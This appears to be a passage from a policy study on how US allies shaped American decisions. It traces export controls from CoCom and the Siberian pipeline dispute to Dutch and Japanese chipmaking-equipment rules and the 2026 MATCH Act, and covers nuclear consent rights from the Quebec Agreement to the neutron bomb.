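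The United States did not respond as Dulles had warned. On 5 June, according to Hansard, a British minister told the Commons that London had heard nothing from Washington about the announcement. The same day, Eisenhower admitted to reporters that he saw little advantage in the differential. Macmillan, by now prime minister, wrote to him that he was pleased the disagreement had caused little trouble in Congress or the press (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). CoCom survived. The British had freed themselves and other allies from a joint rule, but American companies still faced a complete US ban on trade with China.

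In early 1958 Britain asked for another large cut, this time in the controls on the whole Communist bloc. Dulles told the National Security Council that he saw a good deal of merit in Lloyd's argument, and Eisenhower repeated his view that much of the embargo was futile. Apparently no one on the council had agreed with him in the previous five years. The council later took up what its minutes describe as a British plan for a "drastic reduction". Between March and July the list fell from 181 items to 118. Eisenhower already agreed with Britain but had failed to impose his view on his own officials, and the British proposal gave him an occasion to do so. The 1958 cut is therefore a better example of Putnam's silent ally than of coercion.

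Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom, distinguishes two aims in these disputes. A strategic embargo withholds goods that would help the enemy's armed forces, while economic warfare tries to weaken the enemy's whole economy. In his account, the allies accepted economic warfare during the Korean War but afterwards would support only a strategic embargo. This explains why they cut the embargo lists without leaving CoCom. It also suggests that an ally's threat to withhold cooperation is most believable when Washington asks for more than the ally's own security requires.

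### The Siberian gas pipeline

The United States tried to go beyond the narrower embargo in November 1962, when it asked its allies not to sell large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the request to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany forced its companies to cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored NATO's decision, and Italy and Japan also went on selling. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the pipe embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

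Two decades later, the dispute was over Siberian gas. West European companies had agreed to buy it, and European banks and governments provided credit so that the Soviet Union could buy the pipe and compressor stations from European industry. The Reagan administration feared that the project would make Western Europe dependent on Soviet gas and bring the Soviet government hard currency. European governments saw the project as a way to depend less on Middle Eastern oil and to keep factories open during a recession.

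Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. On 29 December President Reagan announced sanctions against the Soviet Union, which he held responsible, and stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to it. The ban covered a critical component of the pipeline, the General Electric rotors that formed the spinning cores of the turbines that would drive gas through the pipe. Firms in Britain, West Germany and Italy were building turbines around these rotors. Some rotors had already reached Europe, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique held a General Electric licence to make them, so the Europeans still had a possible source.

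At Versailles in early June 1982, Reagan asked the other leaders to restrict credit to Moscow. They agreed to vague language on prudence, and the French and West German leaders played down even that. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by foreign subsidiaries of American companies and by foreign companies using American technology under licence. The extension, which also covered contracts signed before the ban, closed the route through Alsthom, at least on paper.

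The four governments with the most at stake responded differently, partly because their laws gave them different powers. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 allowed ministers to forbid companies to obey foreign trade measures that damaged British interests. France relied on a law that let it requisition a company's services. West Germany had no comparable power to compel its companies.

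| Government | What it did in 1982 | Main company |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ordered four companies on 2 August not to comply with the American ban | John Brown |
| France | Announced on 22 July that contracts must go ahead; issued a binding order on 23 August | Dresser France |
| Italy | Declared that companies should honour their contracts | Nuovo Pignone |
| West Germany | Advised its company to deliver, without a legal order | AEG-Kanis |

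Dresser France was the hardest case for Washington, because a Texan company owned it. American law forbade it to ship its compressors, but French law required it to. It shipped them at the end of August. The Commerce Department then cut it off from American goods and technology, and did the same to other European suppliers as their equipment left port. The department soon limited these penalties to oil and gas equipment. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned firm, Sensor Nederland, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union, and rejected the American ban as a defence. The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 later made this kind of resistance a standing rule.

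On 13 November Reagan lifted the December ban on oil and gas equipment and its June extension. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet Union, to sign no new Soviet gas contracts during the study, and to strengthen CoCom. The French government said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement.

### Why Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions

Opposition from American business probably made the sanctions harder to maintain without being enough to end them. General Electric lost its rotor sales, and Caterpillar lost orders for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. The companies and their supporters in Congress had been objecting since December, but Reagan widened the ban in June anyway.

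The cabinet was divided as well. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the wider ban, while Secretary of State Alexander Haig opposed it and was away in New York when Reagan approved it. Haig resigned a week later. His successor, George Shultz, also thought the dispute was damaging the alliance and began negotiating a way out. The change of secretary helps explain the timing, because Shultz had the president's confidence and Haig by then did not. But the cabinet had been divided for months, and the hardliners had been winning until the summer.

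The biggest change by the autumn was that Washington knew what the Europeans would do. In June officials could hope that companies would choose the American market over a Soviet contract. By September equipment was at sea, and even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest friend among European leaders, had publicly condemned the attempt to break existing contracts. Further enforcement would have meant heavier penalties on European industry and on subsidiaries of American companies, and a longer quarrel with Britain, West Germany and Italy in the year before they were due to accept new American nuclear missiles. Allied defiance, which left an unpopular policy unable to achieve its purpose, is therefore the strongest of the explanations.

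The agreement on studies let Reagan present the retreat as an exchange. National Security Decision Directive 66, a declassified presidential order of 29 November, treated the allied commitments as the basis of a tougher common policy. In May 1983 energy ministers agreed to avoid undue dependence on any one gas supplier but set no binding limit. CoCom's members did tighten licensing and enforcement after a meeting in 1985, and they also brought in military advisers and added machine tools and chipmaking equipment to the embargo list, according to the National Academies. Those measures served the narrower strategic embargo, which the allies had never opposed. The allies gave up almost nothing on the pipeline itself, and Siberian gas reached Western Europe in 1984.

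Events in Poland may also have influenced Reagan's decision, but they were probably not the main reason for it. The Polish authorities released Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, at almost the same time as Reagan's announcement. However, martial law was still in force, and Reagan kept other sanctions he had imposed over Poland, such as the ban on flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot. If Poland had been his main reason, he would have had little cause to lift the measures Europe was resisting and keep the others.

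Bruce Jentleson's *Pipeline Politics* (1986) compares the energy disputes of the 1960s and the 1980s and finds that American leverage over the allies had weakened between the two. West Germany, for example, depended on American troops for its defence in both periods, but it cancelled contracts in 1962 and supported its companies in 1982. The realist argument that security dependence settles such disputes cannot explain this difference. A realist could reply that Bonn, the most exposed of the four, was also the only one that would go no further than advising its companies. That caution was partly due to its lack of a suitable law. Bonn also had the other three governments alongside it in 1982, as it had not in 1962.

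The Europeans also had a good argument about fairness. Reagan had ended the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, and on 30 July 1982, in the middle of the dispute, he extended the grain agreement for a year. His officials argued that grain sales drained Moscow's hard currency while gas purchases supplied it. To European governments, it looked as though Reagan was letting American farmers trade with Moscow while stopping European turbine workers from doing the same. Martin's finding that a sanctioning state wins cooperation by bearing heavy costs itself would predict the trouble Reagan had.

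### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Five years later Washington was the one demanding that allies enforce a rule, and they complied. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. CoCom banned such machines, but Toshiba Machine had described them to the Japanese authorities as simpler equipment.

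In 1985, an employee of a Japanese trading firm wrote to CoCom about the sale. The Japanese government questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and did not pursue the matter further until American officials brought more evidence. The sale became public in the spring of 1987. The American government maintained that the machines had helped Soviet submarines run more quietly and escape detection. The machines' exact contribution is uncertain because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before they arrived.

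In June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. The chairman and president of Toshiba resigned the next day. Japan had already barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, and in September its parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. Norway shut down the Kongsberg trading subsidiary and passed a new export-control law in December. The Norwegian police investigation also exposed sales of milling machines by a French company, Forest-Liné, and French authorities arrested four of its executives.

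These concessions, together with lobbying by American companies that bought Toshiba components, softened the punishment. The law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company. The parent companies lost federal contracts for the same period, with exceptions, and Toshiba could keep selling its computers and televisions to Americans.

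Japan and Norway had much less room to resist than the Europeans did over the pipeline. The sale broke a rule that their governments had accepted and written into national law, so neither could claim that Washington was imposing its policy on them. The United States also did not need control over a factory abroad to carry out its threat. Congress could vote to close the American market, where Toshiba's annual sales were many times what the machines had earned. An ally's freedom to withhold cooperation was therefore most useful before it agreed to a control. After that, the informal system that let it refuse new controls gave it little protection from punishment for breaking existing ones.

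### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members closed it and kept many of its restrictions in national law. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 and now has 42 participating states, including Russia. Like CoCom, it is not a treaty and needs every member's agreement to change its control lists. But unlike CoCom, it does not let members veto each other's exports. Governments exchange information about certain sales and refusals. A government that licenses a sale of listed goods that another member has recently refused may have to report it, but the sale can still go ahead.

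Washington lost more from this change than its allies did. In CoCom it could stop a French or Japanese firm's sale of a listed computer by objecting in Paris. Under Wassenaar it can only persuade the exporting government or apply American law to the foreign product. The allies lost their seldom-used formal say over American exports of listed goods but gained the right to make their own licensing decisions. This gives them more to offer when Washington wants a particular sale stopped.

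Allies can still keep an item off the multilateral list, but this gives them less influence than it did under CoCom, when one ally's refusal left Washington without a joint control. In Wassenaar, Russia can refuse too, and it blocked proposals in 2022 and 2023 for new controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. Governments that wanted the controls adopted them anyway. Spain, the Netherlands and the United States wrote national rules, and Britain, Canada and others followed in 2024 with rules that largely matched. Because Washington no longer needs unanimity to build a common control, one reluctant ally cannot stop the rest. That ally can still leave its own list unchanged and let its companies sell. How much influence this gives it depends on whether those companies make something that nobody else can supply, and whether American law can reach them.

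## Rights of consent and consultation: nuclear weapons

CoCom's members could refuse a control because their own factories made the goods, but they had no similar leverage over nuclear weapons. Until 1949 only the United States had any, and an ally that feared their use could not prevent it by withholding exports. Allies therefore sought promises about how Washington would decide. A right of consent lets an ally say no, and a right of consultation lets it give its views before the decision. A promise of information may mean only that the ally is told early.

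### The Quebec Agreement

British scientists contributed most at the beginning. In 1941 the British government's MAUD Committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its findings helped persuade the United States to start a full-scale programme. By early 1943 the American programme had outgrown the British one, and its managers were withholding information from Britain. They believed they could finish without British help and suspected Britain of wanting the technology for its post-war industry. Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, and the two leaders signed a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

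In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". The preamble said that pooling British and American brains and resources would produce a bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the joint work.

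In return, Britain let the president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it would receive after the war. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser, quoted the wording in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which says that Churchill "expressly disclaims any interest" beyond what the president considered fair. The two countries would share research fully but arrange case by case how to share information about large plants.

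British scientists then joined the American project, including about two dozen at the Los Alamos laboratory, and London helped secure uranium from the Belgian Congo. This help was useful but did not give Britain a chokepoint. Roosevelt also wanted to keep his main wartime partner content, and the consent clause barely constrained him while there was no bomb and both countries had the same enemies. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan. They also agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it.

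### How Britain consented in July 1945

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need its view on using the bomb. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, mainly discussed what form their consent should take. Churchill initialled a text on 1 July. Three days later Wilson announced at the Pentagon that his government agreed to the bomb's use, and the committee took note, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The consent covered any target in Japan and came twelve days before the first test showed that the bomb worked.

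The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing concluded that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that London hoped its compliance would help prolong atomic cooperation after the war. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, puts more weight on Churchill, who kept the project secret from most of his Cabinet and from the chiefs of staff. When Anderson asked him to inform more people, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin.

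Anderson, Lord Cherwell (the science adviser) and Lord Halifax (the ambassador in Washington) all had reservations about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. Halifax went on his own initiative to Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, and raised the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Cherwell thought Britain could not intervene in the American debate at that stage, but he expected the American government to propose its own ways to avoid an arms race.

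American officials took the clause seriously enough to ask for British consent and record it. Churchill wanted the bomb used and never considered refusing, so the right had no effect on American plans, and it is unknown what American officials would have done after a refusal. In practice, only Churchill could exercise the right. The officials who might have used it to ask for a warning had no authority to do so.

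### The McMahon Act

Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so it wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. The act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, stopped the government from sharing information about making atomic weapons or the material for them. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that McMahon had said to him there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the agreement.

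Cooperation was already failing before the act passed. In November 1945 Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When British negotiators tried to turn this into a working agreement, the Americans replied that they would have to register it with the United Nations, which could harm talks there on international control of atomic energy. They also doubted that they should help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

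Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. According to Arneson, Attlee also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less readily on information, which would benefit Britain. Truman answered that the phrase in the memorandum covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

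Britain still had uranium to bargain with. An interim deal of July 1946 divided new ore equally between Britain and the United States. Britain had little immediate use for its share, so its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain held about 3,200 tons.

### Trading away the consent clause

Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were disturbed to find that the president needed British consent to use an American weapon. They discussed it with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, in November 1947, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. Lovett said the British feared reprisals against their own cities if the United States used the bomb in a European war. He promised to remove the consent clause and move most of the British uranium to the United States. Vandenberg said that if this failed, he would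 propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan.

The State Department did not want to trade aid for uranium. Lovett told colleagues that no British government could be expected to give up an asset so important to its security for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. But he also warned that if the talks failed, uranium would probably enter the congressional debate on European aid (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members*, 1947). In December, he asked Secretary of State George Marshall to explain this urgency to Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary (Lovett, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, 1947). American diplomats could thus present the danger to British aid as coming from Congress, without making a threat themselves.

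In a draft of his report to Congress, Lovett (1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*) said the British delegates arrived with Cabinet instructions not to give up a single pound of uranium. Midway through the talks they went home to consult and came back ready to agree. Lovett attributed the change to his argument that nobody in the West would be secure if a uranium shortage held back American bomb production. Britain's need for American money probably also mattered.

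The two governments and Canada reached a *modus vivendi*, an interim working arrangement, on 7 January 1948. It annulled their earlier atomic agreements with a few exceptions, none of which preserved the consent clause. They recorded it in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, so the administration did not have to submit it to the Senate as a treaty.

| Subject | What the United States obtained | What Britain obtained |
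|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Freedom to use it without British consent | The same freedom, for a bomb it had not yet built |
| Uranium | All Congo production for two years, and most of the British stockpile | Enough ore for its current programme |
| Information | Access to British research | Exchange in nine agreed areas, within the limits of American law |
| Civil industry | Nothing new | An end to the president's power over British commercial use |

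Lovett thought the terms on information were "heavily loaded in our favor". About five years later, Arneson acknowledged that the United States had shared less than Britain would have liked.

Britain therefore lost its right of consent while the United States still badly needed the uranium Britain held. Britain could have withheld it, but that would have slowed production of the American bombs it relied on for protection, at a time when it was asking Congress for aid. This supports the realist argument about security dependence. The clause was also weaker than it appeared. Roosevelt had agreed to it secretly and without congressional approval, so a later president could have disowned it when Britain tried to invoke it.

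### Attlee in Washington

On 30 November 1950, as Chinese armies drove back United Nations forces in Korea, Truman told reporters that the government had always been actively considering using the atomic bomb. The White House quickly added that only the president could authorise its use and that he had not done so. Britain no longer had a right of consent over the bomb's use, and Attlee flew to Washington because he feared that Britain would be drawn into an American war with China.

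American officials advised Truman to make no commitment that restricted the United States, but to stress that he hoped never to use the bomb and expected to move in step with Britain. On 7 December, after speaking privately with Attlee, Truman went further and told their advisers that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it (Jessup and Arneson, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*).

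The promise lasted a day. While Truman and his advisers were preparing the joint communiqué, Lovett reminded them how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to the Quebec clause. Arneson drafted new wording, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson got the British to agree to it. In the published text, Truman told Attlee of his "desire" to keep him "at all times informed" of developments that might lead to the bomb's use.

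American officials then asked the British to remove the spoken promise from their minutes, saying the president had corrected it. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950*, Attlee had also sought consultation for Canada, where the difference between "inform" and "consult" became contentious.

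Attlee won a promise to be kept informed but had no visible effect on policy. There is little sign that Truman was about to order a nuclear attack, though some accounts credit Attlee with preventing one. The paper Truman's officials prepared for the talks blamed sensational press coverage for the impression that he was actively considering using the bomb in China. Acheson and George Marshall, by then defence secretary, already wanted to keep the war limited. The talks also did not rule out using nuclear weapons later, and in April 1951 Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to the Air Force for possible use in the Far East.

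### Consent over British bases

Britain had a stronger claim over its own airfields. American bombers had been stationed there since the Berlin blockade of 1948, and most of them could not reach Soviet targets from the United States. In September 1951 Herbert Morrison, then foreign secretary, told Acheson that it would be very bad if the British learned that their bases had been used only after a bomb had fallen. Jessup recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Acheson saw no difficulty in consulting the British beforehand about using those bases, but would not extend the commitment to American action elsewhere. Acheson said that if anyone asked the president whether he had an agreement forbidding him to use the bomb, the answer had to be no.

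In January 1952 Truman and Churchill, back in office, publicly reaffirmed that using the British bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". They added that the decision would depend on the circumstances at the time, which left Washington some room to argue that an attack had made consultation impossible.

American planners nevertheless treated the need for permission as real. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), a top-secret paper on how the president should decide to use atomic weapons, provided for approaching other governments and singled out those "whose consent is required before their bases can be used" for atomic strikes. Because this paper was internal, it is better evidence of the planners' view than a communiqué written partly to reassure the British public.

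Britain's contribution to the wartime project was temporary, so the consent clause brought the United States no further benefit once American scientists could build bombs alone. The bases were a continuing contribution, because the Air Force needed the airfields every day and a president who broke his word about them could lose them. But the right covered only bases in Britain, and a president could still order a strike from Guam or Nebraska without asking the British government. Britain gained a further safeguard when it hosted 60 American Thor missiles from 1959, because launching one required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys.

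### How cooperation resumed in 1958

Morrison had also asked Acheson to seek an amendment to the McMahon Act. Acheson replied that the administration had twice been about to do so. The first attempt failed when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British mission, turned out to be a Soviet spy, and the second after Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from the British programme, defected to the Soviet Union. Congress loosened the act slightly in 1954 but still kept weapon designs from allies.

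Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and then worked on a hydrogen bomb. On 3 July 1958 it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States, which allowed the two countries to exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and technology. Prime Minister Macmillan called the agreement "the Great Prize".

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Macmillan arrived in Washington less than three weeks later, and by 25 October President Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, on 8 November, came too late to explain the promise. Earlier British tests that year may have contributed, since the British government had presented them as a success even though they fell short of what their designers wanted.

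Earlier diplomacy had helped. Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act unfair to Britain. In March 1957 he and Macmillan met in Bermuda, where they began repairing relations after the Suez crisis and Macmillan agreed to accept the Thor missiles. But Eisenhower had been president for almost five years without persuading Congress to share weapon designs. Sputnik best explains the timing, because it made American scientific superiority look less certain and gave legislators a reason to pool effort with allies.

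Britain's own bomb had the most influence on the terms. Under the amended act, the United States could share sensitive design information only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified in 1958, and another successful hydrogen bomb test that April strengthened its case. France tested a bomb in February 1960 but got no comparable agreement, so trust between governments also mattered.

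Britain recovered much of the access it had lost in 1946, this time under an act of Congress and a published agreement. It did not recover the right of consent it had held under the Quebec Agreement. Its rights over American use of nuclear weapons still came from the American bases in Britain. In June 1958, officials agreed on a procedure for those bases that left the decision to the president and prime minister personally.

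### The Nuclear Planning Group

West Germany could not follow Britain's approach, because it had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954. Yet by the mid-1960s thousands of American warheads were in Europe, many in West Germany, and NATO expected to use them there if Soviet forces broke through. The United States first considered a fleet of missile ships that several allies would jointly own and crew. When that plan failed, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966.

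NATO's Nuclear Planning Group brought American and allied defence ministers together to discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. It had seven members at first, and the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy held permanent seats. American officials shared information about weapons and plans that they had previously kept from most allies, and British and German officials drafted much of the early guidance on using short-range weapons. Guidelines from 1969 gave special weight to the views of any member if NATO would use the weapons on its territory or launch them from there.

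The president still made the final decision, but allies gained a part in setting the assumptions behind it, years before a crisis. Risse-Kappen would expect this to have changed American decisions, but that is hard to test because the group's work affected plans for using nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one since 1945.

The duty to consult also had a gap, because it covered use but not alerts. On the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including those in Britain. It told London only after deciding, and most other allies later still. This did not break its promise on British bases, even though the alert put those bases in greater danger.

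### The neutron bomb

West Germany had its clearest effect on an American nuclear decision when the United States asked it to host the neutron bomb. This small warhead released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than other nuclear weapons. NATO planners wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery shells, to kill Soviet tank crews while doing less damage to German towns. When the *Washington Post* disclosed the programme in June 1977, critics in Europe attacked the bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared property.

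President Carter was uneasy about the neutron warhead and did not want to take the political blame for producing it when allies would not say they wanted it. He asked them to commit to deployment before he approved production. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt replied that production was an American decision, since his country was not a nuclear power. He would accept the weapon on German soil only if NATO jointly backed the deployment and at least one other country on the European continent also took it. He also wanted the West to offer it first as a bargaining chip in arms control. Finding another host country was the hardest condition to meet, because the most likely candidates, Belgium and the Netherlands, faced strong opposition at home.

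By March 1978 officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce production of the weapon and offer to forgo deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missiles. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States would deploy the weapon in about two years. Carter cancelled the meeting at which NATO was about to endorse this plan. His main advisers wanted to go ahead, but he leaned towards ending the programme. The German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, flew to Washington to argue against ending it. On 7 April Carter announced that he would defer production.

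German conditions had made it harder for Carter to go ahead with the neutron bomb, but Schmidt had defended the weapon against much of his own party and was furious when Carter abandoned the plan. Carter's own reluctance was also necessary, since another president might have accepted the compromise. Genscher's visit probably helped turn a cancellation into a deferral, so German influence worked both for and against deployment.

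Ronald Reagan's decision in August 1981 suggests that a host country could prevent a weapon's deployment on its territory but not its production. He ordered full production of neutron warheads without first obtaining an allied promise to take them. He kept them in the United States, and they never went to Europe. West Germany had no signed right to block the weapon, but NATO intended to use it on West German territory, and the president could not deploy it there without German agreement. Britain's written right of consent, by contrast, had lasted less than five years.

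## Control of an essential input: chipmaking equipment

West Germany could keep the neutron bomb off its soil because NATO's plan depended on German territory. American policy on Chinese chipmaking similarly depends on Dutch and Japanese machines. The United States can stop its own companies from equipping China's advanced factories, but those factories will still get much of what they need if ASML and its Japanese counterparts keep selling to them. The US government has therefore sought Dutch help since the first Trump administration and Japanese help since 2022.

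### What the machines do

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern and add material. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the factory's process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33,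 so at the same k they print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

A factory without EUV can still make finer features by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but every pass takes time and risks misalignment. Only about 40 per cent of the chips made this way are usable, against the usual 80 per cent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, accepts these losses to make AI processors for Huawei. Because SMIC can make these processors without EUV, Washington kept asking for further restrictions after the Dutch had stopped EUV exports to China.

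ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and builds most DUV machines. Nikon also makes immersion DUV machines, while Canon makes older types. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists all three companies as primary targets of the MATCH Act. Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies the machines that coat wafers before exposure and develop them afterwards. American companies are strong in etching, deposition and measurement, but none makes a comparable lithography machine.

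Servicing matters because the machines drift out of alignment and their parts wear out. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would take longer to have an effect, because the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

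### The understanding of January 2023

The United States won its first concession from the Dutch over a single EUV machine, which a Chinese customer had ordered during Trump's first term. The machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence then lapsed, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that argues for leaving such bargaining to the president. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Whether the Dutch received anything in return is not public.

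On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, without waiting for allies to do the same. It also required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Production counted as advanced at 16 nanometres or below for processors, 18 nanometres or below for working memory, and 128 or more layers for storage chips (Allen and Goldston, *U.S. Allies’ Export Controls*, 2025). ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. Its Dutch employees could still serve them, and the company could still ship DUV machines from the Netherlands. An American official acknowledged to Reuters that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join.

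Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that her country would not copy the American measures one to one. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text, so the rules the two allies then issued are the best evidence of the terms.

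Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, under a 1949 foreign-trade law. Some Japanese policymakers and executives worried about provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers, as Park (2026) notes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. The Dutch rule took effect in September 2023 and covered ASML's newest immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. Its legal basis was an article of the EU's export-control regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds.

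Japan and the Netherlands gave Washington much of what it wanted, but they refused to name China as the target or to adopt an equivalent of the American rule restricting citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers. The Dutch also left two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, outside their controls. In return, both governments kept control of licensing and their companies gained time to deliver existing orders. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024.

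### Dutch licences for older machines

The Dutch left older machines out of their export controls, but the United States restricted them within a few months. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring an American license when ASML sold the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories. The rule used a zero threshold, meaning that it covered machines with any American content, but an ally can exempt its machines by controlling them itself.

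The Dutch government added both models to its own controls in September 2024. ASML then told its shareholders that it would apply to The Hague, rather than Washington, for licences to export them. Amuse on X presents this as American pressure working, since the Netherlands now controlled machines that it had declined to restrict a year earlier. The Dutch government had also regained authority over Dutch exports and could judge each application itself. This counts as an exemption on the scale used to measure influence, but the Dutch had to adopt most of the restriction to get it.

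### The exemption of December 2024

By then Washington wanted its allies to restrict sales to more Chinese factories and to limit servicing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had warned allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan adopted anything like the American Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. EU member states have no such lists, and Allen and Goldston found that Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. ASML also continued to service machines in China.

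On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing even one chip made with American tools. In Allen and Goldston's view, effectively every chip in the world is made with such tools. But BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other states whose controls it considered comparable, so Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling under their own governments' rules.

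South Korea and Taiwan received no exemption, although South Korea is a treaty ally that hosts American troops, so alliance membership was not enough. Controlling a chokepoint was not necessary either, because several exempt states make hardly any chipmaking equipment. The United States made a threat in July, the Netherlands introduced a control in September and the exemption followed in December, which suggests a bargain with the Dutch. Until the governments open their records, it is impossible to say whether the exemption was a reward or whether BIS had intended it all along.

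The exemption created the commercial grievance behind the MATCH Act. An American toolmaker could not supply many Chinese factories, while a Dutch or Japanese competitor needed only any licence its own government required.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the Senate version on 13 April with Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer, giving it sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

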